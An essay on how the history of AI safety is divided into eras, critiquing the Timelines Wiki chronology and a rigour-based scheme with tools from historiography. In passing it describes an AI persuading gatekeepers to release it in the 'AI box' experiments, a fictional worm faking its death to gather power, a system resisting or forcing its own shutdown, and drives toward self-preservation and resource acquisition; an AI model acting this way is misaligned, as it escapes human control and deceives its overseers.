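# How the history of AI safety is divided into eras, and what each division implies

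## What it means to divide a field's past into eras

Periodization means dividing the past into named eras. Historians speak of the Middle Ages and the Renaissance, and computer scientists speak of AI's "winters". Writers on AI safety have divided their field's past in several ways that do not match.

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing harm from AI systems. Some writers use the term for harm of any size, others only for catastrophes. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology on the Timelines Wiki, defines it broadly, as the field working to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. AI alignment is the narrower problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. How AI safety is defined affects where its history starts. In a 1987 article in *AI Magazine*, Mitchell Waldrop called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics", arguing that intelligent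 machines will embody values whether or not their programmers mean them to. The article is early work in AI safety under the broad definition, but belongs to a neighbouring subject if the term covers only catastrophes.

A historian who divides a field's past into eras chooses a criterion, such as funding, method or public attention, and starts a new era when it changes. A boundary event marks the change. Work from before the field's supposed beginning becomes prehistory, which prepared the field without being part of it. A scheme is one complete division of this kind, with its eras, boundaries and labels.

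Two historians can have every date right and still start the field of AI safety in different years, because they use different criteria. If the criterion is the existence of organizations devoted to the subject, the field could begin in 2000 with the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Anything Alan Turing or Norbert Wiener wrote about machines in the 1950s and 1960s is then prehistory. A historian who goes by the kind of machine under study could instead start the field in 2012, when the deep neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, and SIAI's first twelve years would also be prehistory.

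### Descriptions that depend on later events

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto explained why historians can say things about an event that nobody present could have said. He called such statements narrative sentences. As Chiel van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), a narrative sentence refers to at least two events separated in time but describes only the earlier one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes an event in 1618 but also refers to the war's end in 1648, so no one in 1618 could have known it was true.

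Danto illustrated the point with an imaginary Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it all down at once. The Chronicler's entry for 1618 would record the outbreak of a war, but not of the Thirty Years War. Van den Akker tests for the difference by changing the tense. Someone can say "the war begins" as it begins. "The Thirty Years War begins" is in the present tense grammatically but refers to the past, because the war must have both begun and ended before anyone can tell whether the sentence is true. Words such as "anticipates", "began", "gave rise to" and "correctly predicted" usually mark a narrative sentence.

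Histories of a field depend on words like "began." SIAI was founded in July 2000, but the statement that its founding "began the age of AI safety organizations" is true only because other organizations followed.

"Wiener stated the alignment problem in 1960" is a less simple case. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote something close to it in 2016, when they said that the problem of deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who set its objectives "was stated clearly by Norbert Wiener in 1960". Wiener, a mathematician, had written an article on automation. Readers in 1960 could not have described the article as a statement of the alignment problem, since they did not yet have that concept.

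*What did Danto show?*, a paper in the philosophy of science, gives two reasons why the best description of an event may be available only in hindsight, even if the record made at the time was complete. The first is that the matter may still be open. When a biological population splits in two, there is not yet any fact about whether a new species has begun, and there will be none for many generations. The second is that the fact may already exist but observers lack the concept for it. In 1831, Charles Darwin and Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of Cwm Idwal, a valley in Wales, for fossils. They walked past scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines, which Darwin only later recognized as the plain marks of a glacier.

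A reader who has the modern concept can mostly check whether Wiener's 1960 article contains it, because the text has not changed. Rereading the article cannot settle whether Wiener founded AI safety, because that depends on what other people did afterwards. Evidence that the idea is in the article is therefore not evidence that a field grew out of it.

*What did Danto show?* argues that philosophers have made too much of Danto's cases, whose practical importance it considers negligible. Astronomers also redescribe old observations, as when they find black holes in photographs taken before anyone had the concept, and everybody already knows that an open question has to wait for its answer. That seems right about science in general, but Danto's point has some practical use in periodization, because the latest era in a scheme usually has no end yet. Van den Akker notes that calling Danto's own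 book an "instant classic" in 1965 would have rested on enthusiasm and early reviews, whereas calling it a classic in 1985 rested on twenty years of use. A name for the years since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is still an early judgement, like the one in 1965.

### Prolepsis and presentism

The historian of political thought Quentin Skinner called the misuse of hindsight the "mythology of prolepsis". As Åsard explains in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, historians make this mistake when they focus on a work's historical significance instead of what its author was trying to say and do. Skinner allows that one may call John Locke a founder of liberalism, or Machiavelli a founder of modernity, but it is an error to treat the founding as something either man intended.

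Skinner also held that we should not say people meant or achieved something if they could never have come to accept that description of it. Van den Akker sees no conflict between this rule and Danto's narrative sentences, because a historian can report what people thought they were doing and also describe the event in terms they did not have. We can apply the rule to prehistory by asking whether an author would accept the modern term as a description of their work once someone had explained it. Wiener was writing about the consequences of automation, and might well have accepted that his article stated what people now call the alignment problem. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and notes that people sometimes discuss it in connection with an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. It is hard to imagine Shelley accepting that as an account of what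 the novel was about.

Two more of Skinner's "mythologies" are relevant to the search for forerunners. One is to treat scattered or incidental remarks as a doctrine. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. A historian would have to show from the rest of the paper that this proviso amounts to a theory of control. The other error is to infer influence from resemblance. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2013 Jonah Sinick pointed out similarities between Wiener's 1960 article and the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SIAI. Those similarities alone do not show that Wiener influenced Yudkowsky.

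These errors come from a broader habit, presentism, which means judging or describing the past by the concerns of the present. Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) is the best-known attack on it, though the book did not use the word. Butterfield criticised historians who sided with Protestants and Whigs, praised revolutions so long as they had succeeded, and produced a story that is "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". A Whig history of AI safety would run from amateurs to professionals, or from speculation to science, and end at the author's own research programme. It would leave out abandoned lines of work, including any that people abandoned for bad reasons.

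Not all presentism is a fault, however. *In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage, 2022) lists at least five things that historians mean by the word and defends some of them. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce held that all history is contemporary history, because historians choose their questions according to present needs. This is true of the history of AI safety, since hardly anyone would search the journals of 1960 for warnings about machines if people were not worried about machines now. Presentism becomes a fault when historians let present concerns determine their answers as well as their questions.

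### Whether history needs periods at all

Jacques Le Goff, a French historian of the Middle Ages, argued in *Must We Divide History Into Periods?* (2015) that cutting up the past is never "a neutral or innocent act". The main example is the Renaissance, which most modern historians treat as a period of its own. Le Goff treats it as only the last part of a long Middle Ages in the book's conclusion, which the publisher also printed separately as *Periodization and Globalization*.

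The labels have a history too. Le Goff traces the practice of dividing time into periods back to the Book of Daniel in the sixth century BCE, but historians broadly agreed on periods only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The idea of the Renaissance as a distinct period dates from the nineteenth. The idea of a "Middle Ages" owes much to Petrarch and began to develop in the fifteenth century as a negative name for an earlier time, according to a review of Le Goff's book in La Vie des idées.

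Once a boundary between eras exists, institutions organize their work around it. Helen Fulton (2015), reviewing Le Goff's book, recalls a university department in which medievalists could not teach any text written after 1550, so they could teach Thomas Wyatt but not Edmund Spenser or Shakespeare. Something similar could happen in a young field if reading lists and courses start at a boundary event and leave students to find earlier work on their own.

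Even so, Le Goff did not want to abolish periods. Woolf's *Periodization: a Defence* finds his book less provocative than its title suggests, because Le Goff concedes that students need an intelligible chronological framework and that periodization became a mainstream practice only when history began to be taught. An essay in Inside Higher Ed goes further, arguing that a crude scheme does little harm compared with the later pleasure of discovering that the past was richer and its borders more porous. This defence works well for students who go on studying history, but it is weaker for AI safety, where a newcomer may read one brief history and then move on to research.

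A second reason to keep using periods is that they allow comparison. To find out whether research on AI risk grew faster after some event than before it, historians have to choose two periods and count something in each. If they state what they counted, others can at least correct their scheme.

### The winter of the 1970s

One era in the history of AI itself may never have happened. An "AI winter" is a period when faith in AI and funding for it dwindle. Wikipedia listed two major ones, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues that the first did not happen in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column for *Communications of the ACM*.

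In the usual story, the boundary is the Lighthill Report of 1973. The applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill advised Britain's Science Research Council against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence, British support collapsed, and funders in other countries began to ask harder questions. Haigh points out that the council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. It is unclear whether an attack on one laboratory caused an international collapse, or how it could have. American funding also changed for separate reasons. In 1973 Congress, worried by the military's influence over universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from supporting work without a direct military use.

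Haigh then looks for signs of the winter in the number of people involved in AI. SIGART was the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members when the Lighthill Report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also uses Google's Ngram viewer, which tracks how often a term appears in a large body of English text. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Any stall in its use came in the mid-1960s, which historians usually describe as a golden age.

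ARPA had given most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review, so any cut hurt a few famous laboratories most. Researchers from those laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so people came to remember their bad years as a winter for the whole field. A history of AI safety drawn from the recollections of two or three organizations could be distorted in the same way.

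The evidence has limits, and Haigh presents it as a first step. Joining an interest group takes little effort, and the SIGART Bulletin itself described part of the AI world as a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Mentions in print go up when critics write about AI as well as when researchers do. Neither source measures grants, so the money at the leading laboratories may well have shrunk while the community around them tripled. The late 1970s could therefore count as an AI winter by grants to elite laboratories but not by the number of people in the field.

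Removing the first winter also changes the lesson. With two winters, AI's history looks like a cycle of hype and disappointment, and readers will naturally expect it to repeat. Haigh accepts only the later winter. The next column in the series describes a government-funded bubble in the 1980s around expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the two-decade slump after it burst. One bubble and one slump are weak evidence for a cycle. Haigh's refutation of the earlier winter also depends on periods, because it compares 1969–1973 with 1973–1978.

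### Fifteen dates

People disagree much less about the dates in the history of AI safety than about how to divide it into eras. Most of the dates below appear in *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing publishes *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener publishes *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. |
| 1965 | I. J. Good writes *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. |
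| 1993 | Vernor Vinge publishes *The Coming Technological Singularity*. |
| 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found SIAI. |
| 2005 | Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro publishes *The Basic AI Drives*. |
| 2012 | The neural network AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest. |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
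| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. |
| 2016 | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. |
| 2020 | OpenAI unveils the language model GPT-3. |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT. |
| 2023 | The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |
| 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute; its US counterpart becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. |

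Even a bare list of events involves choosing what to include. None of these fifteen events falls between 1965 and 1993, although people wrote about the subject in those years. For example, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) reported Edward Fredkin's views on the difficulty of aligning the goals of smarter-than-human machines with those of people. Eight of the fifteen events date from 2012 or later. Biologists call a similar bias in the fossil record "the Pull of the Recent", which Armitage mentions as related to presentism.

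### Five questions for any scheme

1. What is the criterion? Some authors state it. With others a reader has to work it out from what changes at each boundary, and may find that one boundary marks a new method and the next a burst of publicity.
2. Which event is pivotal? A famous book or conference makes a convenient date, but the criterion should actually have changed at about that time.
3. What becomes prehistory? Authors can end up there because they worked before the boundary, or because they worked outside the circle that the historian knows.
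4. What lesson follows? A division into eras often carries advice about whom to trust, what to fund or what to expect next, and the advice may need more support than the dates can give it.
5. What evidence would count against it? For the winter of the 1970s, membership figures did. If no document or count could embarrass a scheme, its eras are only names.

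## Eras by public attention and organizations: the Timelines Wiki

Issa Rice wrote the first version of *Timeline of AI safety* in 2017, and Vipul Naik later expanded it considerably. A table at the top divides the field's past into five periods. The page then gives highlights for each year since 2013 and a long list of events, starting with the seventeenth-century story of the Golem of Chełm, a servant that grew too large to control.

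Two of the periods refer to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits.

| Years | Rice and Naik's label | What they put in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1950 | Fictional portrayals only | Stories about robots that escape human control |
| 1950 to 2000 | Scientific speculation + fictional portrayals | Writings by Bill Joy, Vernor Vinge and I. J. Good |
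| 2000 to 2012 | Birth of AI safety organizations, close connections with transhumanism | SIAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; money from Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn |
| 2013 to 2022 | Mainstreaming of AI safety, separation from transhumanism | SIAI's new name, OpenAI and many new research centres; money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy |
| Late 2022 onward | Explosion of AI in the public consciousness | ChatGPT, a race between companies, calls for a pause, the first government summit and institutes |

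Rice and Naik do not name a criterion for their eras, and no single one would produce all four boundaries. In 1950, scientists join novelists in writing about the subject. In 2000, the first organization appears. The 2013 boundary is based on reputation, as famous people begin to endorse the subject and its organizations move away from transhumanism, while the last boundary is based on publicity.

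Using only one of these criteria would change the eras in the table. A historian who used only organizations would have no reason to start an era in 1950, but might well start one in 2023, when governments set up their first AI safety institutes. One who used only public attention would have to consider starting an era in 1984, when *The Terminator* showed audiences a machine intelligence that tries to exterminate humanity.

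The periods still form a connected story, in which the audience keeps growing until it includes the general public. The release in the last row made AI famous, but it also set off what Rice and Naik call an "arms race". This complicates the lesson a reader could easily draw from the periods, that the field advances by becoming respectable and well known.

The first boundary is roughly right, but its label is too strong. The list includes two works from before 1950 that Rice and Naik class as publications rather than fiction. Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) raised the possibility that machines would replace humans as the dominant form of life, and a 1948 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann discussed machines that build more complex machines. The entry for 1950 is Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which they include for the Turing test. Turing's remark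 that we should "expect the machines to take control" came a year later, in a different text.

### Where the prehistory came from

Of the 31 events that Rice and Naik list before 2005, thirteen have footnotes that lead back to Luke Muehlhauser's writing, including twelve of the 23 from before 2000. Six entries cite *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas that he posted in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started. Four more cite his 2013 post on MIRI's blog about the jurist Richard Posner, in which he also listed earlier work on AI risk. The entries on Edward Fredkin and Turing each cite another of his posts. The entry on Vinge cites LessWrong's *History of AI risk thought*, a summary based on the same series as the 2012 timeline.

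Muehlhauser was running SIAI when he posted the timeline on 31 March 2012, so he chose much of what now serves as the prehistory to his own organization's founding. Other people have since drawn on his selection, so two histories that agree about the early figures may both have taken them from him.

Muehlhauser wanted only significant new ideas and arguments, up to 1993, about AI as a potential catastrophic risk. He left out works that dealt only with whether AI was possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper. When a reader proposed *The Terminator*, he left it out because he could think of no important idea it introduced. Rice and Naik include both works because they were also collecting influential fiction and general landmarks.

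A list of firsts shows when somebody had an idea, but not how many people shared it or whether anyone paid attention. One commenter complained that *AI Risk & Opportunity* was a "cherry picked set" because it left out the sceptics, who in the commenter's view included most qualified people. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the commenter replied that nobody criticises an idea until it becomes popular. This is a fair objection, since most AI researchers of the 1960s may have ignored Good, or thought him wrong, without writing about it.

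Muehlhauser also labelled old works with two terms from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had not yet come out. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines obey an order to protect people by interfering with every part of their lives. Muehlhauser called this "perverse instantiation", which means meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. He called Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), about a computer worm that fakes its own death to gather power in secret, an early case of the "treacherous turn". Rice and Naik later copied his description of Ryan's novel word for word.

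Ryan could hardly deny that the worm in his novel deceives people, so by Skinner's standard the description is acceptable as an account of the plot. It is more doubtful as an account of what Ryan was doing, because it treats a thriller as a contribution to a theory that did not exist in 1977.

MIRI introduced Posner on its blog as by far the most-cited legal scholar of the twentieth century, and his *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) discussed the dangers of artificial general intelligence at some length. Muehlhauser thought the analysis "intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition", but then described where it agreed with that tradition and where it differed. Rice and Naik quote this assessment in their entry, so someone who reads only the entry learns how Posner's views compare with Yudkowsky's but little about the rest of the book.

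Muehlhauser did not necessarily set out to glorify SIAI. When a reader asked whether the history was worth writing, he answered that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had developed these ideas, and could help estimate how often people reach such conclusions independently. One reader of a companion post, *AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far*, laughed on finding that its third major section was a biography of Yudkowsky and called his elevation to "the pantheon of history" premature. Another said the post had reduced their own hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%.

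### One rule before 2000 and another after

Rice and Naik say they tried to include important fiction and scientific speculation from before 2000 "as comprehensively as possible". From 2000 they were more selective, and looked for commentary that was relatively notable or that changed the conversation about AI safety "in specific communities". They also tried to include the launch of every AI safety organization and most AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder.

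The year 2000 therefore marks a change in how the timeline's entries are chosen as well as a change in the field. A forgotten book from 1966 can be included because it contains the right idea, while a similar book from 2016 would need to have influenced somebody, so the number of entries is a poor measure of growth. In December 2017 a reader, Evan Sandhoefner, tweeted a screenshot of everything up to 2002, which then made up a fifth of the timeline, to show how progress on AI safety was accelerating. Progress may well have been accelerating, but the screenshot could not show this, because the stricter rule after 2000 excludes recent commentary while the rule about grants adds dozens of entries from the years when Open Philanthropy was active.

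The yearly highlights raise a similar problem. A reader once asked why they started in 2013, when earlier events seemed more interesting. The reply was that the full list went back further, and that 2013 seemed to be about when enough began to happen each year. The full list gives this limited support, since its counts put the jump in 2014. Leaving aside one project dated only to 2011–2013, it has four entries for 2011, none for 2012, six for 2013, twelve for 2014 and twenty for 2015.

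The list has no entries for 2012, so it also omits AlexNet, though the decisive change of those years may have been in the technology. It includes little technical research on safety either. In a note at the end, one of the editors says that the list should include some of the work of Abram Demski, a technical researcher, but that the editor does not "know enough to decide" which parts matter most. A general editor can more easily recognize the launch of an institute or the award of a grant, which may partly explain why organizations play such a large role in the scheme.

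Rice and Naik also give yearly counts of mentions on Google Scholar, which appear to be an independent check. Mentions of "artificial intelligence safety" rose from 7,600 in 2000 to 26,000 in 2012 and 52,700 in 2019. They grew about 11% a year both before and after 2012, with no sign of a new era in 2013.

The counts are unreliable, though. For 1980 they include 463 mentions of "friendly artificial intelligence", two decades before Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The searches almost certainly picked up papers that contained the three words in unrelated places. The counts probably measure the growth of the computing literature, which could hide a real change in a small field.

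### SIAI's singularitarian years

A singularitarian believes that greater-than-human machine intelligence will transform the world and that people should work to bring it about well. SIAI began as a fully singularitarian organization. It said in its tax filings that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It planned to build a machine that could make itself more intelligent and would have benevolent goals. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design such goals.

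Rice and Naik's era of AI safety organizations begins with SIAI, which started as a project to build AI. By 2012, SIAI's leadership was saying that the founders' discussions in 2000 had been about an organization that would specialize in AI safety. Whether SIAI was a safety organization from the start depends on the definition. It was if preventing harm includes building a safe AI before anyone else builds a dangerous one. The timeline includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which build AI systems, partly for the same reason. If the term covers only people who study or restrain AI built by others, the era starts later.

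How much later depends on the source:

- *Timeline of AI safety* has the purpose on the tax filings staying the same from 2000 to 2006 and changing in 2007. Its table of periods describes a gradual evolution during 2000–2012, from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.
- Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the newer aim, which was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Their paper has no date on its first page, but it cites a book from 2005.
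- Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates a "change of focus" to 2013, when MIRI put less effort into public outreach and turned to mathematical research on Friendly AI.

The renaming is also hard to date precisely from these accounts. Rice and Naik's table of periods places it in 2013 or later. The Timelines Wiki chronology of MIRI places it under Muehlhauser, whom Nate Soares succeeded in 2015. In the main list, Muehlhauser announces a new strategy as MIRI's executive director on 13 April 2013, which would put the renaming before then, but the entry's footnote dates the post to 11 December. The old paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues adds to the confusion, because it has MIRI's name at the top but its abstract still describes what "the Singularity Institute" aims to do.

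Dating the purpose, the research and the name separately resolves most of the disagreement. In about 2007, SIAI stopped declaring that it meant to build an AI. It changed its research programme and its name around 2013. The singularitarian period therefore lasted seven years if judged by SIAI's declared purpose, about half as long as the era in the table. It lasted longer if judged by vocabulary, since MIRI still called its subject "Friendly AI" in 2013.

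Other entries from 2000 to 2012 do show a small circle with shared interests. In 2002 and 2005 Yudkowsky ran three "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. All three gatekeepers gave in. SIAI found many of its visiting fellows through LessWrong. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had earlier won a $10,000 prize from SIAI's Canadian branch.

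But the same years include work with no obvious tie to transhumanism, such as Posner's book and a 2005 symposium of the main American AI association, where researchers outlined the field of machine ethics. In 2008 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, on how to build artificial moral agents. Rice and Naik list all of these, but their label for the period fits only SIAI and groups close to it.

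The "separation from transhumanism" after 2013 was also gradual. SIAI sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, but two of SIAI's early backers stayed in the field. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave SIAI $100,000 in 2006 and apparently kept donating in the area until 2015. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave more than ever in 2021, between $15 million and $20 million, much of it for AI safety.

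During these years the field also joined the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. In July 2013 Muehlhauser named the long-term future, which covered AI safety, as one of the movement's four focus areas. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, made AI a priority in 2016. It gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, and in 2019 it funded a new research centre in Washington with $55 million. Rice and Naik list all these events, but their label for 2013–2022 refers only to transhumanism, the movement the field was leaving. "Close connections with effective altruism" would describe the period at least as well as the transhumanist label describes the one before.

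### ChatGPT as a boundary

Rice and Naik start their last period with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. According to a notice on *Timeline of AI safety*, the page gives focused coverage only up to that month and probably misses important later developments, so comparing the number of entries before and after the release would be meaningless. Their figures end even earlier, with the Google Scholar counts stopping in 2020 and the chart of Google searches for "AI safety" in January 2021. They therefore don't measure the explosion in public consciousness for which they name the period.

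The wiki's wording about ChatGPT became firmer with time. In the highlights for 2022, ChatGPT raises the profile of AI and of AI safety, "with the implications only beginning to unfold". In those for 2023, it is "a likely trigger" of the race between companies, and in the table of periods it simply "triggers" the race. The wording thus moves from something Danto's Ideal Chronicler could almost have written to a narrative sentence.

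The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed in November 2022, and so did the FTX Future Fund, which had started funding AI safety that year. A historian who divided the history by funding could start a new era in the same month without mentioning ChatGPT. Some of what changed in 2023, such as which projects survived, may have had more to do with FTX than with ChatGPT.

Even for public debate, GPT-4 is a plausible alternative to ChatGPT as the dividing line. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. On 29 March Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that six months was far too short and that large training runs should stop indefinitely.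 Rice and Naik themselves call GPT-4 "a likely impetus" for this burst of activity. ChatGPT may still have created an audience for the letter.

The best before-and-after comparison in *Timeline of AI safety* comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts and surveyed researchers in 2022 and 2023. Between the two surveys, the expected time until AI would reach human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question. This large change in a single year supports the table's claim that people came to expect advanced AI sooner. The comparison does not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, which also came out between the surveys. The surveys also covered only researchers, so showing that AI exploded in the public consciousness would require polling the general public on the same question before and after November 2022.

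By then, famous people had been warning the public for years. In 2014 Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. Bill Gates said in 2015 that he was concerned too. Rice and Naik count these warnings as part of the "mainstreaming" of the previous period, so their last two periods differ in degree.

Governments had also taken an interest before ChatGPT. In 2016 the White House co-sponsored a workshop on safety and control for AI and published two reports on AI policy. What governments did in 2023 went much further:

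- On 24 April Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Its main job was to find economic benefits in AI, but ministers also wanted it to act as a "global standard bearer for AI safety".
- On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which included a section on standards for safety and security.
- On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The participants, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
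- During the summit the United States announced an AI Safety Institute, and Britain announced that its taskforce, by then under a new name, would become one too.

If the criterion is state involvement, the era starts sometime between April and November 2023, and Bletchley is the natural boundary. Bletchley came eleven months after ChatGPT. Governments need time to react, so the gap doesn't seriously undermine the scheme, but it matters to anyone dating the effects of government policy on the field.

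Some of the people who shaped the new institutions had been in the field for years. In April 2024 the American institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Christiano had helped launch AI Impacts in 2014, co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. Before the appointment became official, VentureBeat reported that some employees feared Christiano's links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity.

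Government interest in safety then weakened, while AI stayed in the news. The Bletchley summit had commissioned an International AI Safety Report, which came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but the delegates there did not discuss it. Safety advocates regarded the Paris meeting, named the AI Action Summit, as a major step backward because it treated AI mainly as a race to be won and paid more attention to jobs, inclusion and the environment than to losing control of AI systems. Later that year, both the British and the American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The Paris summit falls well inside the era that began with ChatGPT if eras are divided by public attention, but it could mark the start of a new one if they are divided by what governments were willing to do about safety.

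## Eras by rigour: from speculation to academic discipline

Rice and Naik's periods follow a growing audience. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, cover much of the same history but divide it by how rigorously people reasoned. Their narrower subject, which they call AI existential safety, includes only AI risks that matter morally at least as much as human extinction. They describe the field as "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline".

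The speculative era lasts until about 2000 and includes Turing, Good and Vinge. Then, in what the paper calls a "paradigm shift", researchers began to treat AI systems as rational agents that maximize expected value, using ideas from decision theory and Bayesian statistics. This second era "culminates" in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The third begins soon after the book came out and runs until the paper was written. Its researchers ran experiments, made forecasts and critically examined the older arguments.

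Burden and colleagues place an "interlude" before the third era to cover deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which took off in 2012. They treat it as a cause from outside the field that brought in talent and money and gave safety researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

### What counts as formal

Burden and colleagues rank the eras as well as date them. They call early speculations the "nascent stirrings" of the alignment problem, which "set the stage" for academic debate. These are narrative sentences in Danto's sense, because they describe early work in terms of later events that nobody could have known about in 1965, when Good was writing.

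In 1950 Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view that machines could think. Accounts that divide the history by rigour quote this to show how speculative the first era was, but it is not evidence of how carefully early writers reasoned about danger.

The boundary at 2000 is also loose. The speculative era includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and Martin Rees's doubts about Kurzweil and Vinge in *Our Final Century* (2003). Bostrom's definition of superintelligence dates from 1998, but it appears in the second era. Burden and colleagues seem to have sorted people by style of thinking and then fitted the dates.

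Little of the work in the second era is mathematically formal. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) proposed a machine whose main goal would be to become friendlier, and which would use Bayesian reasoning to revise its idea of friendliness. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together. Burden and colleagues call the 2004 proposal a design philosophy, not a blueprint. They also report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, which would include *Creating Friendly AI*.

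The nearest thing to a formal result in their account of this era concerns a shutdown button. Nate Soares and colleagues asked how much utility a designer should assign to the button being pressed:

- If the utility is too low, the system has a reason to stop people from pressing the button.
- If it is too high, the system has a reason to make them press it.
- If the designer tries to make the system indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent.

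Soares and colleagues published this in 2015, after the era was supposed to have ended. MIRI's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, the most mathematical programme in the chapter, also belongs to the third era. "Formal" therefore mostly means that people shared a vocabulary of agents, goals and expected utility. This vocabulary was useful because it let critics attack one premise at a time. But Good, a Bayesian statistician, had already argued in 1965 from a definition of an ultraintelligent machine and a premise about machine design to a conclusion. Bostrom developed the idea at much greater length, but that difference is smaller than the one between speculation and formal reasoning.

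Burden and colleagues focus mainly on Yudkowsky and Bostrom in their account of the second era. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, gave some support for that choice in his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), where he said that the published case for existential accidents still consisted mostly of *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. The account covers other work of the decade less well, omitting Posner's book on catastrophes even though it fits even the narrow definition of the subject.

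### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom's best-known example, which he first used in 2003, is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and prevents interference because that would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for only a million paperclips does not solve the problem, because the system could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, and so would have a reason to turn the planet into a machine for recounting them.

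The example rests on two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent machine need not have better aims. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro described such "drives" in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012.

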